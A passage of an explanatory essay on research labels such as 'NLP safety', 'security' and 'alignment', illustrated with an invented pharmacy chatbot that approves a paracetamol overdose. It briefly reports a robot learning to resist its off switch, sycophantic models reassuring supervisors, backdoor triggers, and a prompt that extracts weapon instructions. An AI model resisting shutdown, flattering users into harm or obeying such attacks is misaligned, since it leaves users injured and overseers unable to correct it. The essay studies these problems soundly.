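"NLP safety" describes this work well enough, but researchers seldom use it as the name of a field. They usually name the kind of system, as in "LLM safety" or "safety for conversational AI". Two of the closest matches to the label come from one class in an NLP course at Berkeley. The first slides are headed "Ethics & Safety for NLP" and cover bias, the exclusion of disadvantaged people, the risks of automation, and harmful uses such as surveillance. A talk by Gurevich (2024), *Safety and Ethics in NLP*, follows them.

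The more specific labels have small communities too. The third Workshop on Safety for Conversational AI, held in 2024, published six papers. The TrustNLP workshop series uses "trustworthy NLP" as the general term and lists attacks and defences for "LLM safety" as one topic alongside others such as privacy, fairness and explainability. All of this evidence comes from titles and programmes, and a count of the phrase across the whole literature might turn up more uses.

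Researchers who choose a narrower label rarely explain why. Dinan and colleagues, however, said they treated conversation separately because people see a chatbot as a different kind of partner from a website and may turn to it in a crisis. The abstract of a University of Aberdeen seminar, *Safety in conversational AI*, makes a similar point about how far real conversations differ from written documents. These reasons for specifying conversation do not depend on concerns about human extinction.

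Explicit objections to the word "safety" are easier to find outside NLP. A newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), recommends the term "responsible AI" instead, arguing that AI is not inherently unsafe. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger quotes a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. Some NLP researchers may well avoid "AI safety" for similar reasons, but the papers that use "LLM safety" don't establish this.

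Many other researchers use the broader term "AI safety". In *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models*, Chua, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed work from NLP and machine learning conferences on toxicity, bias, privacy and copyright. They left out extinction and government policy to concentrate on how the models work. The choice of term may also depend on the audience. Yong and colleagues, some of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, used "LLM safety" in the title of their review, which covers weaker protection in languages other than English. A policy primer from the company's research arm, Cohere For AI, describes the same problem as a gap in "AI safety".

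"Language-model safety" is no more neutral than the other labels. Some effective altruists use it for language-model research that they hope will serve long-term goals. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe a survey by Shi and colleagues that includes the risks of autonomous AI under "LLM safety". The label specifies the technology a paper is about but not the kind of harm, which could range from an insult to a catastrophe.

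### Security means there is an attacker

"NLP security" is better established than "NLP safety" as a term. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as work on how vulnerable models are to malicious attacks and how to defend them. Unlike a security failure, which needs an adversary, a safety failure can happen while everyone involved means well, as it did with the person who asked Siri about drinking.

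Computer scientists make the same distinction when they protect messages. A checksum, a number calculated from the message, detects most errors caused by noise in transmission. It does not reliably detect deliberate changes, because someone who alters the message can also calculate a new checksum. Detecting those changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. The distinction has been harder to maintain in AI. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) sets out to define it because people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably.

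Lent and colleagues examined 80 papers published at NLP venues between 2019 and 2024. They covered three sorts of attack:

- An adversarial attack alters an input to make the model give the wrong output.
- A backdoor attack plants a hidden trigger, often in the training data, so that the model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears.
- A data reconstruction attack recovers private text from a model or from the numbers it uses to represent text.

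Lent and colleagues focused less on the attacks themselves than on how researchers published them. In cybersecurity, someone who finds a flaw normally tells the company first and gives it time to fix the problem. This matters because, according to one industry report, attackers had used more than half of the widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. Lent and colleagues found that NLP researchers had not widely adopted this practice, and compared much of the work to that of "gray hat" hackers, who break into systems without permission but with good intentions.

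The choice of label can therefore affect how a researcher handles a newly discovered flaw. Suppose someone finds a prompt that makes a popular chatbot explain how to build a weapon. Someone trained in NLP safety may add the prompt to a public test set so that others can measure the problem, while someone trained in security would expect to warn the company before publishing anything.

Safety and security overlap when someone deliberately gets a model to produce hate speech, which Lent and colleagues count among the harms of poor security. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that only 30% of the safety datasets they reviewed were explicitly described as containing adversarial examples, so users of the rest may not know whether they are testing for accidents or attacks.

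The ACL now has a Special Interest Group for Security (SIGSEC), which aims to connect computational linguists with the information security community. Its ACL Anthology page lists 16 papers from the group's first workshop on the security of large language models, in 2025.

### A pharmacy chatbot and a double dose

The differences are easier to see in an invented case, in which a pharmacy offers a chatbot on its website. A customer with back pain is taking two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day, for a total of 4,000 mg, the usual adult maximum. He writes that it isn't helping much, so he is going to take four tablets each time. The chatbot replies, "That sounds reasonable. I hope you feel better soon." The new dose of 8,000 mg a day could seriously damage his liver.

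Dinan and colleagues would call this both a Yea-sayer and an Impostor failure, because the chatbot agrees with a dangerous proposal on a question that needs a pharmacist's expertise. Weidinger and colleagues would probably classify it as a misinformation harm.

An NLP researcher would ask how often the chatbot does this, and with which customers. She might write 1,000 test conversations with the help of pharmacists. In 500 of them the customer proposes a dangerous dose, and in the other 500 the customer proposes a larger but safe dose, such as two tablets instead of one when the leaflet allows two. The chatbot might approve 60 of the dangerous proposals (12%) and object to 25 of the harmless ones (5%). She would also vary the wording, since a customer who announces a decision may get a different answer from one who asks a question. She would repeat the test in the other languages that customers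 use.

Her fix might be a classifier that passes doubtful conversations to a pharmacist. In a new test, the system approves only 5 of the 500 dangerous proposals (1%) but holds up 100 of the harmless ones (20%). Those delays are probably worthwhile if a pharmacist replies within a minute, but if nobody replies until the next morning, some of those customers will guess. The 1% is also uncertain. With 5 failures in 500 tests, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 2.3%.

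A verification researcher would ask for an exact description of what must never happen, and would not be satisfied with any of these percentages. "The chatbot never approves an overdose" is not exact enough, because the reply in this case contained no number for a program to check. He might therefore redesign the system so that the language model only identifies the product and the proposed dose, and no longer writes dosage advice. An ordinary program would look up the limit and choose between a few sentences that pharmacists had approved in advance. He could then try to prove that this program never shows the approving sentence when the daily total is above the limit.

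His measure of success is whether the proof goes through, and a single counterexample would be enough to defeat it. One might involve a customer who takes 4,000 mg in tablets and another 2,000 mg in a cold remedy. Each product is within its own limit, but the total is 6,000 mg. The requirement would have to apply to the ingredient:

total paracetamol from all products in 24 hours ≤ 4,000 mg.

Once the program provably meets this requirement, he has a fix. But the proof doesn't cover whether the program's inputs are correct. If the language model mistakes one medicine for another, or the customer forgets to mention the cold remedy, the program can approve an overdose even though the proof is valid.

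An existential safety researcher might consider the case irrelevant to her work, since it could not lead to anything like extinction. If she did study it, she would want to find out why the chatbot agreed. She could start by asking the same model for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol without mentioning any plan. If it answers correctly 98% of the time, the failure is not explained by a lack of information about the dose.

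Raters may have liked answers that agreed with them, and training on their preferences may have made the model agreeable. She could test this by comparing the model before and after that training. If it approves dangerous doses more often afterward but answers the neutral question just as accurately, the training has taught it to please people even when this means giving wrong answers to questions it can otherwise get right. She would worry about a much more capable system that had learned to reassure its supervisors about things they could not check. To fix the problem, she would look for a change in training rather than a filter for one pharmacy. The change would have to reduce this kind of agreement on every subject, including those on which nobody had trained the model to disagree.

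The pharmacy could use all three contributions, and none replaces the others. The proof would hold even if the model remained sycophantic, and the retrained model might still approve one overdose in a hundred.

### What a narrower label gains and loses

A label such as "dialogue safety" would have made it clearer to readers what to expect from the NLP researcher's paper, because it names the technology and gives some idea of the harm. It also doesn't commit her to any view about extinction, which helps because people in the field disagree about it. Some people who fear extinction also want separate names. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about it for many years, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that broadening definitions is "usually foolish" and that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly should have different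 names.

"NLP safety" is a less informative label than "dialogue safety" or "text safety". It covers insults, privacy leaks and fatal advice, so a reader would still need the abstract to find out which one a paper is about.

A more serious difficulty is that language models now act as well as talk. According to ACL's call for papers for the 2026 TrustNLP workshop, people now use agentic models, which carry out tasks for them, for coding and web surfing. If the pharmacy's chatbot could place orders, it might send the customer twice the right number of tablets with correct instructions for taking them. A definition of safety that covers only harmful speech would miss that mistake. NLP researchers could reply that a model places an order by writing a command, which is also text. But if "NLP safety" includes everything a model can bring about by writing text, it is hardly narrower than "AI safety".

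Separate labels can keep people from noticing that they are working on the same problem. The Yea-sayer effect, which Dinan and colleagues described in 2021, closely resembles what alignment researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A search for one term may miss work on the other. Dinan and colleagues also called it the ELIZA effect, which adds to the confusion because that name usually refers to people's readiness to believe that a simple program understands them. Karamolegkou and colleagues list sycophancy and ELIZA effects side by side as risks of using language models in healthcare. In a 2022 guide for newcomers to AI safety, Bowman estimated that a small but significant minority of the questions in AI ethics and AI safety overlap, and that much technical work in the ethics community deals with alignment.

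Labels also influence whose views are heard. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that a discipline's boundaries affect which researchers the public regards as experts and includes in political discussions. Governments have set up institutes and commissioned reports under the name "AI safety". An official searching for an AI safety expert could miss an NLP researcher who has studied medical chatbots for ten years under the heading "dialogue safety", though that researcher may know more about the double dose than anyone the official finds.

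## What does "alignment" mean in NLP papers?

In translation research, "alignment" means matching the parts of a text with the corresponding parts of its translation, a practice that long predates chatbots. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) gives an example in which an English sentence is matched with its French version. "Link" goes with "lien" and "two" with "deux", but the matching words do not always come in the same order. The English sentence has "situation for most people", while the French one puts "pour beaucoup" before "la situation". A few words, such as "of" and "them", have no match. The statistical translation systems that came before neural networks learned largely from matched pairs like these.

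Researchers also align whole sentences, which is hard because translators merge sentences, split them and leave some out. The method in *OmniAlign* (2026) turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists even in different languages. For each sentence in the original, it finds the closest candidates in the translation. It then goes through both documents in order, either pairing two sentences or skipping one at each step. Both papers date from August 2026, so the old sense is still in use. The French example comes from a prompt that addresses a chatbot as "a helpful AI assistant for word alignment", and the chatbot itself had probably been aligned in a newer sense of the word.

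Researchers who study conversation use "alignment" in another sense. Mapping Ignorance's *Lexical alignment* defines lexical alignment as unconsciously adjusting one's word choices to mimic a conversational partner. Someone who normally says "couch" may switch to "sofa" after a few minutes with a person who uses that word. In a University of Rochester news item, the researcher Jaeger explains that this makes speech more predictable and so easier to follow, and can influence liking and trust. Shine and Slevc (2025), in *Aspects of Linguistic Alignment Reflect Social, Not Communicative, Pressures*, varied how prestigious and how understandable a foreign speaker's accent was. People copied the word choices of the speaker with the high-prestige accent more, but they did not copy that speaker's grammar more.

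People also reuse the words of machines. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment in which people reused a computer's words more when its start-up screen presented it as a basic system than when it presented it as an advanced one. In that experiment the person adjusts to the machine, whereas in most current work on aligning language models the machine is supposed to adjust to the person. A title such as "Alignment between users and chatbots" could describe either.

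### The senses that came from outside NLP

The word "alignment" was already spreading through academic writing before it became common in AI. For Language Log's *Alignment* (July 2025), the linguist Mark Liberman quickly searched the research literature and compared "alignment" with "results" to allow for the growth in publications. In the early 1970s, "results" was more than ten times as common. By 2010–2014 "alignment" was ahead, but it has since fallen behind again. These counts are rough and cover every field from genetics to car repair.

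Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to bring the word into AI. In an essay for the website Edge, he distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions. A standard AI system chooses the action a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to outcome o, and U(o) is a number for how desirable that outcome is. Researchers had worked hard on the maximising and had left U to whoever used the system.

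Suppose a household robot can bring coffee by a fast route, which succeeds 99% of the time but wakes the baby half the time, or by a slow, quiet route, which succeeds 95% of the time. If the robot's utility function gives 10 for the coffee and counts nothing else, the fast route scores 9.9 and the slow one 9.5. If the function also subtracts 4 for waking the baby, the fast route drops to 7.9 and the slow one is better. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but only the second utility function fits what the family wants. Russell wanted AI research to aim for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He suggested that machines might learn those values by watching people. For example, a robot with an English owner would learn how much tea matters to that person.

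*Human-Compatible AI*, by Gardels, quotes a passage from Russell's 2019 book explaining that he meant "value" in the economist's sense, a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Machines would learn to predict what each person prefers, with a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth if necessary. Because many readers take "human values" to mean morality, Russell recommended talking about preferences instead, but the phrase "value alignment" is still used.

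Eliezer Yudkowsky used "alignment" more broadly. In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky (2015) defined it as the research topic of how to develop sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world. He compared the problem to pointing a rocket in the right direction. He treated Russell's "value alignment problem" as one part of the topic, which also includes questions such as how quickly an AI might gain new abilities. He disliked the name "AI safety" because engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up. He had earlier written about "friendly AI", but changed the term because people kept taking "friendly" in its ordinary sense, according to a reader's comment that Liberman endorsed in Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*.

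Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, prefers a narrower definition. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he used "alignment" to mean what Critch's list calls intent alignment, in which a system tries to do what its user wants. The system doesn't have to be good at it. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it believed the person wanted apples.

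Whether the pharmacy chatbot that approved a double dose of paracetamol is aligned depends on the definition. If it is trying to relieve the customer's pain, as he wants, but has the maximum dose wrong, it is aligned by Christiano's definition. Yudkowsky had far more advanced systems in mind, but a system that damages its user's liver does not meet his standard of good outcomes. On Russell's account, the answer depends on whether the chatbot's objective includes everything the customer cares about, which presumably includes avoiding liver damage as well as relieving pain. If the chatbot is instead trying only to get the customer's approval, it is misaligned under all three definitions.

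"What people want" also needs unpacking. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six things that a system might fit. Imagine a man who asks a chatbot at midnight to write a furious letter of resignation:

- If the chatbot follows his instructions, it writes the furious letter.
- If it follows his intentions, it leaves out the insults, because he still hopes for a reference.
- If it goes by his revealed preferences, it saves a draft, because he has asked for such a letter five times and never sent one.
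- If it goes by his informed preferences, it mentions that he will lose a bonus if he leaves before Friday.
- If it serves his interests, it tries to talk him out of resigning, because he has debts and no other job.
- If it follows values, it also considers the colleagues who would have to cover for him, and suggests giving proper notice.

Gabriel favoured the last option, specifically fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept. A developer who says only that a model is "aligned with its users" might mean any of the six options.

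### How alignment became a training step

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger writes that people worried about existential safety introduced the term "alignment" for the technical problem of making a system that you could safely delegate to. He says most AI researchers were not thinking about this problem, and some found it silly to talk about a machine's intentions.

GPT-3 made the problem practical. It had learned only to continue text, so a user who asked for the French for "apple" might not get it. The user could instead type a list pairing "strawberry" with "fraise" and "orange" with "orange", then end with "apple", and GPT-3 would add "pomme". It could already translate, but it needed further training to do so reliably on request. Krueger says that alignment techniques turned the model into a product that people could use without any cleverness.

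The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human-written answers and then applied RLHF, which they described as aligning the model with its users' intent. In *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues praise them for explaining how researchers, raters and OpenAI itself shaped the preferences used to train the model.

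Researchers at Anthropic described an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. When Bai and colleagues trained such an assistant in 2022, they mostly let paid raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They wrote that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", because they wanted to find out how well their training techniques worked.

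Developers now speak of pre-training a model and then aligning it, and an "aligned model" may simply be one that has gone through the second step. Researchers are still trying to establish that this step produces the intended behaviour.

Krueger's complaint is that people slide from progress on this technical work to the conclusion that AI will turn out well. He separates several questions that the word runs together:

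- Can anyone tell whether a system is aligned? He calls this the assurance problem, and thinks it may be much harder than alignment itself. When a company says that its model is aligned, he takes this to mean only that the model seems that way to the company.
- How aligned is aligned enough? Every current model misbehaves sometimes, so a plain yes or no is misleading.
- Is the system a tool or an agent? A translation app only has to translate when asked. An agent that acts on its own initiative would need a much better grasp of its owner's values before anyone could hand it "the keys to the kingdom".
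- Will today's methods still work on much more intelligent systems, which might be able to fool the people checking them?
- Whose intentions does the system serve? One that does exactly what a company wants may serve profit at everyone else's expense.

He also points out that many researchers now use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want, whereas the original problem was getting them to *want* to do it. A model can fail at a task simply because it doesn't know how.

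These distinctions are useful whether or not one shares Krueger's fears. He also claims that the confusions all make the situation look better than it is, but he offers less support for this. He gives no examples of papers or company statements that made these mistakes, so he shows how the confusion could arise but not how often it does. Confusion can also make the situation look worse than it is. If any unwanted behaviour counts as "misalignment", a reader may picture a machine with plans of its own when a report about a misaligned model describes nothing worse than rude answers.

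### An "empty signifier"

Kirk and colleagues took the phrase "empty signifier" in their title from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. It means a term with no fixed meaning that people with different aims can all support. For example, voters who want lower taxes and voters who want more public spending can both support a campaign for "change". Laclau thought such terms were closely tied to power, because the group that defines them can present its own aims as everybody's.

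Kirk and colleagues think "alignment" works in a similar way. They list papers that take it to mean fitting AI to people's standards, wants, motives, intents, expectations or goals, among other things. Few people object to a system "aligned with human values", though those who use the phrase rarely specify which values they mean, or whose.

A team collecting training data has to be specific about alignment, because somebody must write the question that raters will see. Kirk and colleagues therefore ask which aspects of a model's behaviour an alignment dataset covers, and who decides what the words for them mean. They call a dataset broad if raters give only a general judgement, such as which answer is better, and specific if raters judge named qualities, such as honesty. In a prescriptive dataset, the researchers decide what the words mean and write detailed guidelines for the raters, while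 in a descriptive one each rater decides.

They adapted the second distinction from earlier work on hate speech. A platform enforcing its rules needs moderators to apply them consistently, so it treats disagreement among moderators as error. A researcher studying how different people perceive hateful language needs to record the disagreement, because averaging the responses would remove the differences being studied.

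The two questions give four combinations. Kirk and colleagues place many existing datasets among them, including these from OpenAI, Google, the model-comparison site Chatbot Arena and Anthropic:

| | Broad | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive** | OpenAI's summarisation data: raters choose the best summary, following detailed instructions on what makes a summary good | Google's dialogue data: raters judge safety, informativeness and quality as the guidelines define them |
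| **Descriptive** | Chatbot Arena ratings: internet users choose the better of two answers, with no definition of "better" | Anthropic's red-teaming data: people try to provoke harmful answers and decide for themselves what is harmful |

Broad questions can pick up qualities that nobody thought to ask about, but they don't record why raters chose an answer, and raters may take shortcuts such as favouring the longer one. Specific questions reliably capture the qualities they name, perhaps at the expense of others. Descriptive data may be less democratic than it looks, since Kirk and colleagues note that a few American crowdworkers, or whichever internet users happen to be interested, often end up deciding for everyone.

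Kirk and colleagues recommend none of the four and ask only that researchers say which they have chosen. Some researchers have plainly not decided. Kirk and colleagues quote Ziegler and colleagues, who call the evaluation of summaries subjective but, on the same page, discuss raters' disagreements as noise. A Stanford dataset uses Reddit upvotes as a measure of helpfulness, though users can upvote a comment for any reason. In another study, raters had to say how far an edited answer improved on the original "in terms of alignment with human values", with no further explanation.

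Across NLP as a whole, "overloaded" describes the word "alignment" more accurately than "empty", since Christiano's definition and a translator's both have clear content. The charge of emptiness fits best where researchers promise alignment with "human values" without saying more. The grid does not record who the raters were or how the researchers combined their answers, although both affect the trained model. Some qualities hardly need defining. Kirk and colleagues cite a Polish dictionary of 1745 whose entry for "horse" says that everyone can see what a horse is. The length of an answer is similarly obvious, but harmlessness needs a definition.

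### What 281 papers were trying to align

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, looked at how a whole literature uses the word. They wanted papers on what they call sociotechnical alignment, which concerns whether an AI system's behaviour is socially desirable. They started with the ACL Anthology, the online archive of NLP research, and narrowed it down in stages:

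1. The archive held 37,260 entries from 2022 to early August 2025, of which 34,135 had abstracts in English.
2. A search for seven keywords, including "align", "value", "moral", "feedback" and "prefer", left 1,089 papers that matched at least two.
3. An algorithm grouped these by topic, and the researchers removed groups that were clearly about something else, such as medicine, computer code or machine translation. That left 790.
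4. Three master's students in computational linguistics read the titles and abstracts of all 790 and judged that 497 were about alignment.
5. Of those, 291 had a social side, while the other 206 were purely technical. Removing ten that dealt with images or other media left 281.

The students' work is evidence of the confusion in its own right. Before starting on the full set, they labelled two batches of 50 papers, and Dönmez and Falenska measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

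κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of papers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. The readers were trained and had written instructions, but their average kappa on whether a paper was about alignment at all was only 0.55 for the first batch, and one pair of students scored 0.42. The average rose to 0.80 after the readers discussed their disagreements and received more guidance.

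Dönmez and Falenska then sorted the 281 abstracts into ten clusters by vocabulary. They made a table with a row for each abstract and a column for each term, in which a term scores high if it is frequent in that abstract and rare in the others. An algorithm approximated this table as the product of two smaller ones. One lists the typical terms of each topic, and the other gives the strength of each topic in each abstract. Each paper goes into the cluster for its strongest topic. The last column gives a rough idea of what counts as "aligned" in each cluster.

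| Cluster | Papers | An aligned model... |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, veracity and stereotypes | 45 | treats different groups fairly |
| RLHF, reward models and human feedback | 39 | scores well with a model of raters' choices |
| Preference data and ranking of answers | 36 | gives the answers people prefer |
| Safety against harmful behaviour | 32 | refuses harmful requests, even from users who try to trick it |
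| Theories and datasets of values | 28 | shows the same priorities as some group of people |
| Personalisation | 25 | suits the individual user |
| Moral beliefs | 22 | judges moral questions as people do |
| Multilingual training | 21 | behaves well in other languages too |
| Factuality and consistency in dialogue | 17 | gets facts right and does not contradict itself |
| Culture | 16 | fits the expectations of a particular culture |

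This kind of algorithm requires the number of topics to be set in advance, so a different number would have produced a different table. Even so, the topics vary widely. A model could do well by the standard in one row and badly by the standard in another, for instance if it adapts so closely to a prejudiced user that it repeats the user's stereotypes.

The students also labelled each paper with one or more alignment targets, meaning the behaviour it was trying to produce. The most frequent label, "underspecified", went to 69 papers, about a quarter of the total, whose abstracts did not make the target clear. Safety came next with 62, followed by culture (33), social and demographic factors (32) and personalisation (31). Only 19 papers were labelled as bias and fairness, although bias was the largest cluster, and nearly twice as many papers were labelled as safety as were in the safety cluster.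 Labelling and clustering measure different things, and neither gives a firm figure for how much NLP research deals with safety or bias.

The search missed a good deal of relevant work. "Safety", "toxicity" and "bias" were not among the seven keywords, so a paper on one of these topics was included only if it also used two of the keywords. Dönmez and Falenska left out "norm" because it returned too many irrelevant papers, so they may have missed work on social norms. The groups they removed in the third step also included one on AI agents. Their own term, "sociotechnical", appeared in only four abstracts in the archive, so most of these 281 papers belong to a category that their authors did not name.

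Labelling from abstracts probably exaggerates the vagueness, because a paper may explain its target in the main text. An unspecified target is also not always a fault. Someone who has found a cheaper way to train on raters' choices may have no particular behaviour in mind, because the method works for any behaviour. Still, most people read only the abstract of most papers, and three trained readers could not tell from a quarter of these abstracts what the system was supposed to do.

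### The behaviour and the reason for wanting it

Dönmez and Falenska's main proposal is to separate the alignment target (the desired behaviour) from the normative concept (the standard that makes it desirable). Targets include safety, fairness and low toxicity, while normative concepts include values, morals, norms and preferences. Different concepts can justify the same target. For example, one team might want fewer insults because raters prefer polite answers, and another because it believes that insulting people is wrong. If raters turned out to prefer insulting answers, only the second team would still have its reason for reducing insults.

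Dönmez and Falenska take their definitions from social science. Values are broad priorities that people carry from one situation to another, such as equality. Norms are expectations about conduct in a particular role or setting, such as disclosing one's sources. Morals are judgements of right and wrong, such as that lying is wrong, and breaking them brings stronger blame than breaking norms. Preferences are often only a stand-in for any of these. They advise researchers who have measured preferences not to write "human values" unless they can justify inferring values from preferences.

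Many papers do not keep to such definitions. Dönmez and Falenska cite seven papers that tie values to an established theory or questionnaire, and 14 that use "values" as an umbrella term for things as different as raters' feedback, ranked lists of rules and patterns inside the model. The balance is better for morality, where they cite 11 well-grounded papers and 10 loose ones. These citations are examples and not a full count. They closely read all the papers on values, morality and culture, but only a selection of the rest, so they know less about how the other clusters justify their choices.

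A paper that follows their framework states the target, the normative concept, the method and the theory behind these choices. It also says whose judgements it represents and how far the results apply. Take an invented abstract from a bank, which says, "We present a pensions chatbot aligned with human values." Rewritten, it might read:

> When customers ask how to invest their pension, our chatbot states the main risk before the expected return. We chose this behaviour because our customers give high priority to security, one of the basic values in Schwartz's theory. We measured their priorities by giving Schwartz's questionnaire to 600 of them, all over 50 and living in Germany. Forty of these customers then compared pairs of answers, and we trained the chatbot on their choices. On 500 new questions it put the risk first 92% of the time, up from 40%. We have not tested it with younger customers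 or in other countries.

The first sentence states the target, and the second states the normative concept and theory. The rest covers the method, the population and the limits. The new version is about ten times as long and much less impressive, which may be partly why people write the old one.

It also lets critics ask whether people who value security really want to hear about the risk first, or whether the 40 customers who compared answers were typical of the 600. They can also object that a pensions adviser should follow customers' interests instead of their values. The framework can't settle that objection because, as Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge, social science can clarify what values, norms and moral judgements are, but not which of them should govern a system's behaviour. If the bank had appealed instead to what people expect of a good adviser, its standard would have been a norm,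 which is the concept Mark Riedl put into the name "normative alignment".

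## What is "normative alignment", and is it clearer?

At a workshop in Atlanta in August 2022, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, showed a slide comparing normative alignment with value alignment. The Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) reproduces it. Riedl described value alignment as constraining an agent from doing things contrary to human values, and normative alignment as biasing an AI towards outputs that "conform to expected societal and cultural contracts". He added that the values in value alignment are often Western and increasingly consequentialist, meaning that actions are judged by their results.

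Suppose a household robot goes out to buy groceries. A constraint against theft stops it from leaving without paying, but it may still push to the front of the queue, since that saves time and injures nobody. A robot biased towards what people expect in shops would usually join the end of the queue, though it could go ahead if another customer waved it forward. Riedl has long treated such behaviour as part of safety. In Science Friday's *How Do You Teach a Robot Right From Wrong?*, he asks whether robots will be safe, and counts cutting in line and insulting people as harms alongside physical damage.

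Riedl's contrast combines two independent distinctions. A constraint forbids an action, while a bias only makes it less likely. Values are priorities that people hold, while norms are expectations about conduct. A developer could bias a system towards human values, or forbid it to break one particular norm. RLHF, which many papers describe as aligning models with human values, biases a model rather than constraining it. Riedl's definition of value alignment is therefore stricter than what many NLP researchers do under that name.

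### Does Riedl avoid "AI safety"?

Riedl uses "AI safety" for his own work. He lists it among his research subjects in an interview with the games company Hidden Door. In an earlier interview with Conn, *Ethics And Creativity In Artificial Intelligence*, he said that explaining a system's behaviour is a key part of AI safety. He also described research on off switches. A robot that earns rewards by working loses them when someone turns it off, so it may learn to prevent this. His team's solution was to connect the robot to a simulated world when someone presses the off switch, so that it carries on as before without detecting that its real body has stopped. People who worry about existential safety study the same problem.

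Hidden Door's interviewer also asked how to deal with ethics and safety in AI games. Riedl replied that such discussions are really about bias, by which he meant racism, misogyny and other toxic output. This is a fair description of what games companies worry about, since children may see the output. It does not describe what effective altruists mean by "AI safety", or Riedl's own work on off switches. He then separated this sort of bias from normativity, which covers things like how to behave in a restaurant. (His slide uses "biased" in a different sense, for a tendency that developers create on purpose.)

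Riedl adopted "normative alignment" as his alternative to "value alignment" after years of similar work under the older name. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) announced Quixote, a system by Riedl and Brent Harrison that learned acceptable sequences of actions from stories, and described this as teaching "value alignment" to robots. Riedl explained the general approach to Conn. His team asked many people to describe the same everyday event, such as catching a plane, and an AI system looked for the steps that the stories had in common.

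Riedl explained why he preferred norms at a Stanford workshop in November 2023. According to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), he argued that nobody can encode values precisely enough to stop an agent from getting around them. The grocery robot, told to "pay for what you take", might leave one cent on the counter. People manage without a complete set of rules because they adapt their behaviour to the setting, and Riedl wanted AI systems to learn to do the same from stories, which are full of examples.

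This is a good argument against writing rules by hand, but a weaker one for choosing norms over values, because a system can learn values from examples too. Stuart Russell, for instance, proposes that machines learn people's preferences by watching what they do.

### Learning manners from a comic strip

To learn norms from stories, a system needs some indication of which characters are behaving well. Novels rarely make this explicit, but *Goofus and Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, does. It shows two boys in the same situation, where Gallant always acts properly and Goofus acts improperly. In an invented example, Gallant waits for his turn on the swing and Goofus shoves another child off it.

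In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, including Riedl and Harrison, took 1,387 sentences from the *Goofus and Gallant* comics. They labelled everything Gallant did as normative and everything Goofus did as non-normative, then replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that the classifiers could not rely on the names. They trained several classifiers on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half.

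The best classifier, based on BERT, matched the comic's own label 90.8% of the time, up from 61.4% before BERT was trained on the comics. Twenty people who tried the same task scored 81.8%. The classifier had been trained on hundreds of examples of one strip's idea of good behaviour and the people had not, so its higher score doesn't mean that it understood manners better than people do.

Frazier and colleagues then tested the classifiers on *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and on plot summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars* and *Doctor Who*. With no further training, the BERT classifier was right about 74.1% of the *Plotto* sentences and 65.0% of the science fiction. Accuracy on *Plotto* is a weak measure because most of the sentences had the same label. An older type of network scored 73.7% there, even though its answers had almost no correlation with the correct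 labels (0.06, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing). BERT's correlation was 0.34 on *Plotto*, compared with 0.82 on the comic, so only some of what it had learned carried over. After extra training on labelled sentences from each source, its accuracy rose to 83.8% on *Plotto* and 87.4% on the science fiction.

### Training GPT-2 to break fewer norms

In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020), Peng, Li and colleagues, again including Riedl, used classifiers of this kind to change what a language model writes. They fine-tuned separate copies of the smallest version of GPT-2 on three collections of stories, so that each copy wrote in the style of its collection. The collections were *Plotto*, the science fiction summaries, and ROCStories, a set of five-sentence stories about ordinary events such as going for a jog.

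They then trained each copy again. The model received a sentence from a story and wrote the next one, s. The classifier read the new sentence and gave it a score C(s), which was 1 if the sentence was normative and 0 if not. Non-normative sentences received a penalty:

u(s) = ρ × β × (1 − C(s)) × L.

L is the average word loss, which is higher when the model gives the sentence's words a lower probability. ρ sets the overall strength of the penalty. β is 1 − 0.05i, where i is the number of training rounds so far, so the penalty shrinks as training goes on.

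Take ρ = 1 and a sentence with an average word loss of 3, after four rounds of training. β is then 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.8. If the sentence is "He stole her purse", the classifier should give it a 0, and the penalty is

1 × 0.8 × (1 − 0) × 3 = 2.4.

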